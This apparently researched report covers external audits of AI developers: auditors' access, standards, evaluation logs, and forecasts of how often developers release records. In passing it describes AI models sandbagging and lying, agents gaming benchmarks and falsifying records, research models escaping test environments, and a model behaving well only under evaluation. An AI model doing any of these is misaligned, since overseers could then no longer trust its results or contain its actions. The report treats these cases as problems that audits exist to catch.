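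Both sides intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. They have not settled the details, so the pilot's record of approved and declined requests may also influence what Transluce asks for next.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

Auditors have begun to write down the terms they think an audit requires. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with outside evaluation, publishes a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it as the basis for documenting its conditions at OpenAI. The Forum also cites METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's principles as early examples of the standard's adoption. Readers can compare audits that use the standard because the evaluators have to account for the same conditions.

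The Forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's promise. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. They have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings.
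- Developers admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Developers can ask for redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that survives them.
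- Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The 2026 agreements only partly meet these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each admitted more than one organisation. METR and Transluce control their own conclusions, and neither takes a fee from the developers it assesses. Transluce also has a direct route to a board committee, which is consistent with the letter. But in the completed cases developers could redact any non-public information, a much wider category than the critical interests in the letter. Transluce's terms don't include a promise against retaliation, and Transluce says its access also falls short of the fifth condition.

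AEF-1 had users by May, and one of OpenAI's own assessors is applying it, so OpenAI was only partly right when it told NPR that no standards exist. The company may have meant that there are no agreed standards yet for assessors working inside a developer, rather than for outside evaluation in general. The signatories would probably accept this, since they want the conditions for such work to become more standardised and enforced.

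Several signatories work for organisations that carry out these evaluations, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers would gain from wider access. This is a reason for caution about how much access an audit needs, a question in which developers also have an interest. It doesn't weaken the case for editorial control or for limits on redaction. The signatories say that embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, public transparency and access for other researchers.

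### Employees who talk to auditors

An auditor who does not know which logs exist has to find out from someone inside the developer. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how sensitive these conversations can be. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

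The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

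An outsider cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the messages. A company that shares secrets with auditors needs rules about who passes them on, and somebody may have broken those rules. Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who considers telling an assessor about an embarrassing test now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, according to one account, involved contact with an auditor. The approved list of contacts may protect employees, because it is harder for the company to punish a conversation it has authorised.

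### Requests that leave no record

In every case in the table, the developer agreed to give the auditor some access. Developers and auditors announce agreements, and sometimes what an agreement left out, but there is usually no public record of a request that the developer refused before any agreement. An auditor may not disclose a refusal because it hopes the developer will agree next time, or because the discussions were confidential.

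METR's list contains 12 evaluations since March 2023 that it carried out in partnership with a developer, but it leaves out any that developers turned down, so METR's success rate can't be calculated from it. If developers accepted every evaluation METR proposed, the rate was 100%. If they turned down another 36, it was 12 out of 48, or 25%, about the same as Wolins obtained from psychologists in 1962.

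Refusals can also go unrecorded after an audit has begun. METR let companies withdraw from its joint exercise without public notice, so a company could take part for weeks and leave no sign of it. All four named companies stayed to the end, but outsiders cannot tell whether there was a fifth. The record is also unclear when auditors do not ask for access. METR did not ask to use Anthropic's unreleased models, so Anthropic did not refuse, but readers cannot tell whether METR had no need of them or expected a refusal.

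Miyakawa could count the manuscripts that *Molecular Brain* did not accept because, as the editor, he had a record of each. No one keeps such a record for AI audits. Auditors could start by agreeing to publish, perhaps once a year, how many developers they approached, what kind of records they requested and how many developers declined, without naming the companies.

Transluce's planned list will include requests that OpenAI turns down during the pilot, but not anything OpenAI ruled out during negotiations. The requests will also come from an auditor that OpenAI chose, with staff it approved, on a subject it agreed to open. If OpenAI approves 15 of 20 such requests, an auditor without an agreement should expect an approval rate well below 75%.

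## What access adds to an audit and what releasing it risks

When a developer refuses to share logs or training data, an auditor may still reach the right conclusion by other means, such as running more tests. Few researchers have measured how often this works, which requires giving auditors different amounts of access and comparing their answers to a question whose answer is already known.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran the most systematic comparison. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks in place of human auditors, and varied three resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power, measured by the size of the probe. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level gave it the numerical scores behind the answer, and further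 levels gave it access to the model's internal layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

### Three simulated audits

In the first task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and the probe had to detect the swaps. In the third, the probe predicted whether a language model's reply was a lie.

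The table shows how much each resource helped. For fairness, it gives the average error of the estimate. For the other two tasks, it gives the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More queries | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
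| Swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | 4 language models | First internal layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

An auditor can estimate a fairness gap from the model's answers alone, because the gap is a difference between two averages of those answers, and more answers make the estimate more precise. Swapped responses were designed to be plausible, and a probe with access only to the model's yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many queries it made.

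In lie detection, labelled replies and access to a model's internal layers could partly replace each other. Probes trained on 3,000 labelled replies without access to the internal layers scored 0.90. Probes with access to one layer scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 replies and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. For Mistral, one of the four language models, extra replies could make up for the missing layers.

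Auditors and developers can bargain over the kind of access an audit gets. A developer that won't give access to its model's internals could offer more queries instead. An auditor measuring a fairness gap would lose little by accepting, but one looking for swapped responses should refuse.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training examples usually lowered it slightly further. An auditor seldom knows in advance how a model might deceive, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to a real audit.

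Goyal and colleagues did not test access to evaluation logs or training data, which they leave to future work. The results on fairness and swapped responses also come from networks with fewer than 100 neurons, so they may not hold for a leading developer's models.

In a 2025 auditing game that Goyal and colleagues describe, a team with the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the data and the weights, the game doesn't show how much the data contributed. More access also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded exercise in which auditors who could read transcripts and inspect models' internals still could not reliably identify the models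 that underperformed on purpose.

### Scores that changed when someone read the logs

Most of the evidence on evaluation logs comes from researchers who read the logs behind a score and found that the score was wrong. The largest correction concerns τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as a customer service agent and must follow the airline's policy while talking to a simulated customer. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models, starting with tasks that almost every model failed or that better models failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged whether each answer deserved to pass, and the researchers checked the faulty tasks by hand.

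Half of the 50 tasks had errors. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that, on average, models passed less than 2% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts.

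Some increase was inevitable because the search began with tasks that models failed. But the manual checks gave a separate reason to remove those tasks, and another team had already found many of the same faults. In a test of dangerous abilities, an error this large would have made the models look about half as capable as they were.

Kirgis and colleagues also list smaller corrections. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability by 16%. Overly strict marking in CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce scientific results, understated Claude Opus 4.5's ability by 17%.

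Logs can also show that a score is too high. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent program that came with the τ-Bench tests and had examples from those tests in its instructions. The researchers discovered this from the logs after the runs had finished, and dropped the agent from their analysis.

Reading logs takes a long time, so *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompted language models could scan them for leaked answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks that a model could pass by guessing. The scanners found problems in five widely used tests, and people then confirmed those problems. In one CORE-Bench task, a model was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting graph, but it found the labels in the plotting code and never ran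 the programs.

The scanners' reliability varied widely. One based on GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the transcripts with a guessing problem and 74% of those with broken tools, but only about one in six of its warnings about tools was right. A scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of the transcripts with broken tools. The human reviewers who decided which warnings were right had seen the scanners' output, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

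Mohl and colleagues also cite the closest thing to a controlled test of whether logs help find faults. An automated checker called BenchGuard found 83.3% of the faults in one scientific test without transcripts and 91.7% with them, a difference that could be as little as one fault out of 12. On a second test, for which BenchGuard had only summaries of the transcripts, the benefit was inconsistent. There is therefore little controlled evidence for logs, and the case for them rests mainly on corrections like the one to τ-Bench.

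### How many transcripts are enough

An auditor who reads a few transcripts and finds nothing wrong has learned little. Mohl and colleagues estimated that a person needs to read about 75 clean transcripts, or a scanner about 120, to rule out a fault that affects 5% of them. The arithmetic is the same as for the five random samples under the EU's Code of Practice, except that a reader can overlook a fault. If a fault affects a share v of transcripts and the reader notices it with probability s, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

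(1 − s × v)ⁿ

They assumed that a person notices 80% of faults and a scanner 50%. At those rates, a person would need to check 75 transcripts, and a scanner 120, to bring the chance of missing the fault just below 5%. A person reading the Code's five samples would find the same fault only 18% of the time.

Rare behaviour requires far more reading. To rule out something that happens in one run in 1,000, the same person would need to read about 3,700 transcripts without finding it. This matters for safety because the auditor may be looking for a single incident, such as an agent deleting a database.

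### What turns access into evidence

Access to a developer's files does not by itself give auditors evidence. Leading companies have now promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results useful.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that auditors decide first what they want to test, then check that the evaluation log contains everything the test requires, including the model's full instructions. If software labels the transcripts, people should check its labels on a sample that nobody used to develop the labelling rules. Finally, auditors should compare the labels with the scores. If a model cheated mostly on tasks it failed anyway, the cheating did little to inflate its result.

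*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shortcuts. An answer file left where a model could open it does not invalidate a run if the model never used it. A suspicious action does not make a score misleading if it did not affect the submission or the grade. An auditor who counted every exposed file as cheating would accuse developers unfairly.

Developers can check their own evaluation runs for cheating. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, acknowledges that models could cheat on all four of the agent tests it covers, through leaked version histories or by searching the web for solutions. Poolside removed the leaked histories, checked its runs with an automated judge and manual review, and found no significant cheating. An auditor with the logs could repeat that check, which readers of the report have to take on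 trust.

Even a complete log can mislead if the model detected that it was being tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that a deceptive model could behave well during an evaluation and differently in use, and that evaluators therefore need access to models' internals. It adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but its point about timing is sound, because logs of the final tests don't record what a model did during training or internal use.

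### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Auditors and developers often use the word "access" for very different arrangements. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make the differences clear.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and answers | Minimal | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal signals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in ability |
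| AL3 | White-box: full internals and permission to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the audit |

Training data and the results of the developer's own tests count as information in this scheme. The third aspect is time, which ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues mention that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

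They believe their levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, with AL1 as current best practice. If regulators agree, a developer could comply in lower-risk cases while telling its evaluators very little.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor, so the auditor would need a way to confirm that nobody had altered the logs.

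A single scale makes agreements easier to compare, but it doesn't fit well with the results of Goyal and colleagues. An auditor measuring a fairness gap may need many queries at AL1, while one looking for swapped responses may need AL3 even for a minor update.

### Trade secrets and copied models

Developers have several reasons to withhold records, some much better than others. NTIA, a US government agency, accepts in *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* that giving outsiders access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that an evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

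The usual answer is to let auditors read sensitive material on site or through a restricted interface that records every file they open. This can stop them from copying documents but not from remembering them. Banning auditors from working for competitors would help, but so few people are qualified that some developers might be unable to find an auditor.

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust. A developer that can see every query and opened file can work out what the auditor suspects, and could prepare a defence or change the system before the audit ends. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on a computer that the developer has inspected but cannot monitor, though the developer would then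 have less protection against leaks.

Releasing chains of thought carries a more specific risk, because competitors can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, a practice called distillation. This is a good reason not to publish complete logs, but a poor reason to stop an auditor from reading them in confidence. Distillation generally takes many machine-readable examples, and an auditor who reads the logs on the developer's machines takes no copies away. Four developers let METR read raw chains of thought in early 2026, so they evidently considered the risk manageable.

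Sampling reduces the risk further, since 75 transcripts would be of little use to a competitor. It helps less when the auditor is looking for rare behaviour and needs thousands of transcripts.

### Private, dangerous and secret content

Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing training data or records of ordinary use than to releasing evaluation logs. Most tests use invented tasks, so their logs should contain little personal information about users. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising transcripts and restricting who can read them.

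Anonymising the data doesn't work when the auditor needs the personal details. NTIA gives the example of a system that recommends loans, where an evaluator might need applicants' personal data to find out whether the system discriminates. A secure room would limit how far those data spread, but the auditor would still see them, and the applicants may never have agreed to that.

Some material is dangerous in itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may learn how to get around a model's safeguards, or may receive a version that does not refuse harmful requests. A malicious evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Developers can screen evaluators and give each one only what the job requires. They can also delay publishing a successful attack on a model until they have fixed the weakness. But instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous no matter how long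 the developer waits.

The risk of leaking test questions is a weak reason to withhold logs of public tests, because the questions are already available, although the logs may add worked answers. For private tests, a developer could release the logs once it stops using the questions. By then the model may be obsolete, and the logs would come too late to affect the decision to release the model. An auditor could read the logs in confidence while the questions are still in use.

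### Security and staff time

Developers fear that an outsider with access to a model's weights could steal them. In a summary of a 2024 paper, Apollo Research calls this a serious concern and suggests technology that would let evaluators run tools on a model's internals without being able to copy them. The concern applies only to auditors who need the model itself. It is not a reason to withhold evaluation logs, which auditors can read without the weights.

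Staff time is a more practical obstacle, as it was for many of the scientists who declined to share data. Employees have to find the records, remove secrets and supervise visitors, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people who know how to do this may be too busy. A long audit could also interfere with a release date. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditors and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. Kirgis and colleagues also propose common formats for logs.

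These measures make it easier to hand logs over, but they don't reduce the work of reading the logs. Mohl and colleagues cite test runs that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, far more than people could read. Auditors therefore have to rely on software that makes mistakes, and somebody has to pay for the computing.

### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography could let an auditor check some claims without seeing the records. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip where a program can process confidential data and release only an agreed result. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In principle, an auditor could use either to confirm that a published score follows from logs that only the developer can read.

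Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on large calculations. Enclaves also still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

The main problem with a proof is that the auditor has to specify the calculation in advance, and faster computers would not solve this. A proof could have certified the original 20.8% on τ-Bench as correct even though the tasks were wrong, because the arithmetic was right. Somebody had to read the logs to discover the problem with the tasks. A proof about one set of logs also cannot show that the developer has left none out.

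As a simpler measure, the developer could make later tampering easy to detect by publishing a cryptographic hash of each log when a test ends. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the log. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but an auditor who sees the log a year later can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. This would not catch records that were false from the start, such as those that agents falsified before the Hugging Face investigators received them.

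## What forecast the evidence supports

Reading rooms, sampling rules and hashes help an auditor only if the developer grants access. To estimate how often developers will refuse, a forecaster has to decide which past data requests are similar enough to count.

### One request, many reference classes

Reference-class forecasting starts with how often something happened in similar cases, then considers what is special about the new one. In Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how the idea began. He was in a group writing a new curriculum, and comparable projects had failed about 40% of the time. A colleague who knew those projects rated the group slightly below average. Kahneman admits he did not act on this information.

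Kahneman thought the right reference class was fairly obvious in that case. A request to an AI developer is harder to classify. Suppose an auditor asks OpenAI in 2027 for the logs of a hacking test. The request resembles Wolins's letters to psychologists because it seeks the data behind a published claim. It also resembles Cochrane's request to Roche because it goes to a company with commercial secrets. The auditor may also already work in the company's offices. Release rates differ among these classes, and a forecaster can't tell from the rates alone which class to use.

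Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects accounts that define probability as a frequency, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other accounts have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal judgement.

The essay *Multitudinous outside views*, by a forecaster with a strong record, recommends consulting several reference classes instead of searching for the correct one. The forecast needs a wide range unless the classes give similar rates, in which case the choice between them hardly matters.

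### Pooling the early psychology studies

The simplest calculation pools the three early studies of psychologists, by Wolins, by Craig and Reese, and by Wicherts and his colleagues:

(9 + 20 + 38) / (37 + 53 + 141) = 67 / 231 = 0.29

With 231 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 35%. That range accounts only for sampling error, so it is misleadingly precise as a forecast for AI developers.

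Some of the 20 authors counted as successes in the middle study sent only summaries. Without that study the rate is 47 of 178, or 26%, so this flaw is small. The margin also assumes that every author was equally likely to send data, which is a much bigger flaw. Vanpaemel and colleagues report that Craig and Reese's success rate ranged from 30% to 75% between journals.

Sharing rates also vary far more between studies than chance can explain. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bergeat and colleagues received data for 4 of 130 surgical trials (3%). Krawczyk and Reuben received material from 44% of 200 economists. If each author had a 29% chance of sending data, a study as large as the one by Gabelica and colleagues would nearly always find a rate between 27% and 31%, but theirs was 7%. Adding their 123 successes and 1,792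 requests to the pool cuts the pooled rate from 29% to 9%. The forecast therefore depends mainly on which studies the forecaster includes.

Other studies fall between these extremes. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* reports that 22 of 118 authors (19%) supplied some or all of the data and code requested. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that 29% of requests to brain-imaging researchers produced something useful. LMU Munich's experiment obtained research code from 385 of 1,028 eligible social scientists (37%). Its survey of earlier work found that most rates lay between 20% and 45%, with none above 60%. The range of 20% to 45% is a better guide to how an unknown author will respond than 29% with a margin of six points.

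### What refusal cost in each class

The table sets the pooled figure beside rates from other classes.

| Reference class | Release rate | What the holder lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists asked by letter or email, three early studies | 29% | Almost nothing |
| Authors of suspicious manuscripts at *Molecular Brain* | 2% | A place in one journal |
| Trials in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* | 46% | Little, since the paper was already out |
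| Economics and political science journals, 2021–2023 | About 90% of published papers | A place in a leading journal |
| Companies and others holding the main trials behind new EU medicines | 16% | Little, since the medicine was already approved |
| Non-public platform data in the EU | None by September 2026 | Nothing yet, since no company had received a formal demand |

Release was most common where a holder that refused would lose something it could not easily get elsewhere. The apparent exception is *Molecular Brain*, where Miyakawa asked only for data that looked too good to be true, and the authors could submit to other journals. According to *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology*, *Naunyn–Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* similarly lost 320 submissions in 2020, 30% of the total, because the authors did not answer the editor's request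 for original data. The 30% is a share of all submissions, so it doesn't give a release rate among the authors who were asked. The lack of replies also doesn't prove the article's inference that all 320 papers were fake.

The evidence on rules is weaker than it looks in the table. Hamilton and colleagues pooled studies of medical journals and estimated that 33% of authors share data publicly when a journal requires it (95% interval 5% to 69%). They estimated that 21% of requests succeed when a journal requires authors to share on request (4% to 47%). A rule might multiply the release rate several times or have no effect, depending largely on whether anyone enforces it.

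### Four steps to a published finding

A single rate also hides where a request fails. An auditor has to get through four steps: the developer agrees to an audit, it grants access to the logs, the logs are complete enough to use, and the auditor is free to publish the findings. The chance of getting through all four is

P(agrees) × P(grants logs, if it agrees) × P(complete, if granted) × P(publishable, if complete)

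With values invented purely for illustration, this gives

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.17

Announcements usually cover the first step, so counting only agreements would give a rate of 80%. Release requires usable logs but not publication, so its rate is the product of the first three values, or 34%. The auditor publishes findings in only 17% of cases.

If every developer agreed to an audit, which is the first step, the final figure would rise only from 17% to 21%. It would rise from 17% to 30% if auditors with complete logs could publish 90% of the time instead of 50%.

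The method can go wrong in two ways. The first is to use the average chance of passing each step instead of the chance given that the earlier steps succeeded. If half of developers are open and pass each of four steps with probability 0.9, while the other half are secretive and pass each with probability 0.4, the average for a step is 0.65, which gives an 18% chance of passing all four. The true figure is 34%, because the developers who reach the later steps are mostly the open ones. The example is plausible, since TikTok and X differed about this much in their handling of researchers.

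A forecaster can also make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities, since people seldom give a step a probability as high as 0.98. The product leaves out other routes to the logs, such as a court order. Multiplying is most useful for finding the least likely step, and a forecaster should still compare the product with how often whole classes of past requests succeeded.

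### Reasons to expect the same pattern

AI developers seem to have similar incentives to scientists who are asked for raw data. Sharing takes staff time and risks embarrassment, while others get most of the benefit. Opening logs may also help a developer's competitors, which gives it less reason to share than a psychologist has.

Promises are also easy to make in both settings. In LMU Munich's experiment, 28 authors promised their code but had not sent it when the study closed after six months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft called for outside evaluators to work inside AI firms. AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to their posts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since named evaluators, but on narrower terms than an employee has.

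Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has kept such a promise. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents, but adds that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened. An auditor who doesn't know about an incident doesn't know which logs to request.

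A more worrying argument is that those with the most to hide refuse most often. If so, the logs that auditors obtained would make developers look better than they are. The evidence from psychology is thin, because Claesen and colleagues found no robust link between withholding data and visible errors. But the argument may fit companies better than psychologists, because a developer's staff have often read the logs of a test that went badly, whereas a psychologist may be unaware of a mistake in an old file. That is a reason to watch for the pattern among developers, though nobody has yet shown that it exists.

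### Reasons to expect something different

Software saves evaluation logs automatically, which removes many of the obstacles scientists reported. When researchers at LMU Munich asked authors why they had not sent code, 23 said they had never kept any, 20 had lost access to it, 16 had hardware trouble, 15 couldn't find it, and only four objected on principle. A forecast for evaluation logs based on scientists' release rates may therefore be too low.

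Secrecy, however, is a reason to expect less access. LMU Munich's team requested the code for studies based on a public survey. Their authors had no privacy reason to refuse, but fewer than four in ten sent it. Developers have the same reluctance to do unrewarded work and also have valuable secrets to protect. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, then removed most of the best evidence from the published assessment. Secrecy is likely to reduce publication more than confidential access, and to restrict training data more than logs.

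Developers and auditors also deal with each other repeatedly. In the brain-imaging study, authors were less likely to reply to someone they didn't know, which suggests that a familiar auditor will do better than a stranger. But familiarity doesn't guarantee access. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to have no special access for some time. Repeated dealings also give an auditor who wants to be invited back a reason to ask for less.

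Public attention can speed up disclosure, as it did for the Tamiflu reports and after the Hugging Face attack. An experiment at LMU Munich offers a faint parallel. Authors were more likely to send code when the emailed request mentioned science's replication crisis than when it mentioned improving research, the opposite of what the team had predicted. But most requests for evaluation logs will concern routine tests that the public has never heard of.

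The small number of developers makes the outcome hard to predict even if the average chance of success is known. If auditors make 40 independent requests, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance that eight or fewer succeed is below 1%. If the requests are instead split equally among five developers, and each developer has a 40% chance of granting all of its requests and otherwise refuses them all, that chance rises to 34%, because it requires only that at least four developers refuse. A change of management at one developer could move the overall success rate by 20 percentage points.

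The most important difference is that AI developers have no equivalent of the leading economics journals, whose approval economists need and can't get without supplying data. A developer can publish its own safety report and release the model the same day.

### Who could act as the journal

Regulators are the obvious candidates, since they can penalize refusals. But a legal duty does little if officials don't enforce it. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* notes that many researchers and companies ignored a 2007 US law requiring them to report the results of registered clinical trials, and that federal officials did little about it. A regulator would also have to stop developers from looking for a lenient auditor, the way researchers who had submitted to *Molecular Brain* looked for another journal.

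*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so a developer could no longer replace an auditor who asked for too much. But the fee would be opt-in, so the plan would probably need to reward developers for joining, or the most secretive ones might stay out.

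Large customers could refuse to buy a model until an auditor had checked the logs. Governments are the best placed to do this. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law on procurement and on measuring the performance of public programmes lets agencies require more rigorous evaluation. A single agency with strict terms would be in the same position as the journal *Molecular Brain*, because the developer could sell to others. If many agencies and large firms adopted the same terms, developers would have as little choice as economists now have. But customers also want the most capable model and may not be willing to wait for an audit.

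Insurers could do something similar by refusing to cover a developer's liability, or by charging more, unless an auditor had seen the logs. They would have a financial reason to care whether the safety claims were true. This would work only if developers needed the insurance, and a rich company might bear the risk itself. An insurer might also accept a higher premium instead of the logs.

### Six forecasts

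These forecasts cover requests that external auditors make to leading developers in 2027 and 2028. "Condition" means a customer, insurer or certifying body withholds something the developer wants until an auditor has usable records. "Compulsion" means a law, regulator or court has formally ordered the developer to provide them. The ranges are judgements, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual share.

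| Records | Route | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Request | 25% | 10–45% |
| Evaluation logs | Condition | 75% | 50–90% |
| Evaluation logs | Compulsion | 70% | 40–90% |
| Training data | Request | 7% | 2–20% |
| Training data | Condition | 35% | 10–65% |
| Training data | Compulsion | 55% | 25–80% |

The forecast for evaluation logs provided on request starts at about 23%, the average of the rates for the early psychology studies (29%) and the trials behind new EU medicines (16%). Automatic storage, known contacts and the new pilots are reasons to raise that figure, but they are roughly offset by trade secrets and the strict definition of usable, which excludes a sample chosen by the developer. The range is wide because the result depends on a few companies.

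If developers must provide logs to get a contract or insurance cover, the best guess is that they would do so at a rate between *Cognition*'s 49% and the 90% at journals that usually checked the files. *Cognition* reached about 75% once its rule was established. This forecast assumes that someone inspects the logs and that the developer can't easily get the same contract or cover elsewhere. If those assumptions don't hold, the *Molecular Brain* result would be a better guide.

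The forecast is slightly lower for compelled access than for access made a condition, because a developer waiting for a contract wants to finish quickly, while one resisting an order can keep selling its model as the lawyers argue over what is "reasonably necessary". American judges did order OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, but only after a long dispute. The forecast covers orders and excludes applications to a regulator, whose success rate could be close to zero at first, judging by the first year of the EU's rules on platform data.

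The forecast for getting training data on request is much lower because companies treat the data as a trade secret and a legal risk. Only two of 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index named an outsider with direct access. A forecast of zero would be too pessimistic, since OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research includes relevant training data, but auditors who see only a selection can't establish that test questions were absent from the whole collection. If access were a condition of a contract, some developers would probably give up the contract. Legal compulsion has the highest forecast of the three because courts have already made training data available to opponents' lawyers in a locked room, though an order may cover only part of the data.

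Among auditors who obtain usable logs by agreement, perhaps 70% (range 50% to 85%) will be free to publish their main conclusions without the developer's consent. METR and Transluce have already won that right for most of their work. Perhaps 15% (range 5% to 30%) will also be free to publish the supporting evidence. This estimate is lower because developers in the completed cases could redact anything non-public.

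### How to score them

The count should begin with written requests, not announced agreements. A request counts if an external auditor asks a leading developer for the logs behind a named safety claim or for the training data of a named model. Auditors could report their requests in confidence to a body that publishes only totals. Where providing the data or logs is a condition, the count must include developers that withdraw after hearing the terms.

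A request for logs succeeds if, within 12 months, the auditor has usable logs and has confirmed from a second record that no runs are missing. A request for training data succeeds if, within the same period, the auditor can search everything used to train the model and check it for test questions. Partial access counts as a failure, but the totals should list it separately. Researchers who obtained the EU medicines data waited a median of 253 days, so a limit much shorter than 12 months would count many slow releases as refusals, even though 12 months is a long time in AI. If access is compelled, the 12 months start with the formal order.

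The report of results should include two totals, one weighting each request equally and one weighting each developer equally. With only the first, an auditor who sent 30 requests to one cooperative company could make the whole industry look open. The first total determines whether the forecast was correct, and a large gap between the two would show that one or two companies had driven the result.

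The Brier score can measure the accuracy of the best guesses. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. If a quarter of requests for logs succeed, forecasting 25% for each request scores 0.19, while forecasting 80%, the invented figure for agreeing to an audit, scores 0.49.

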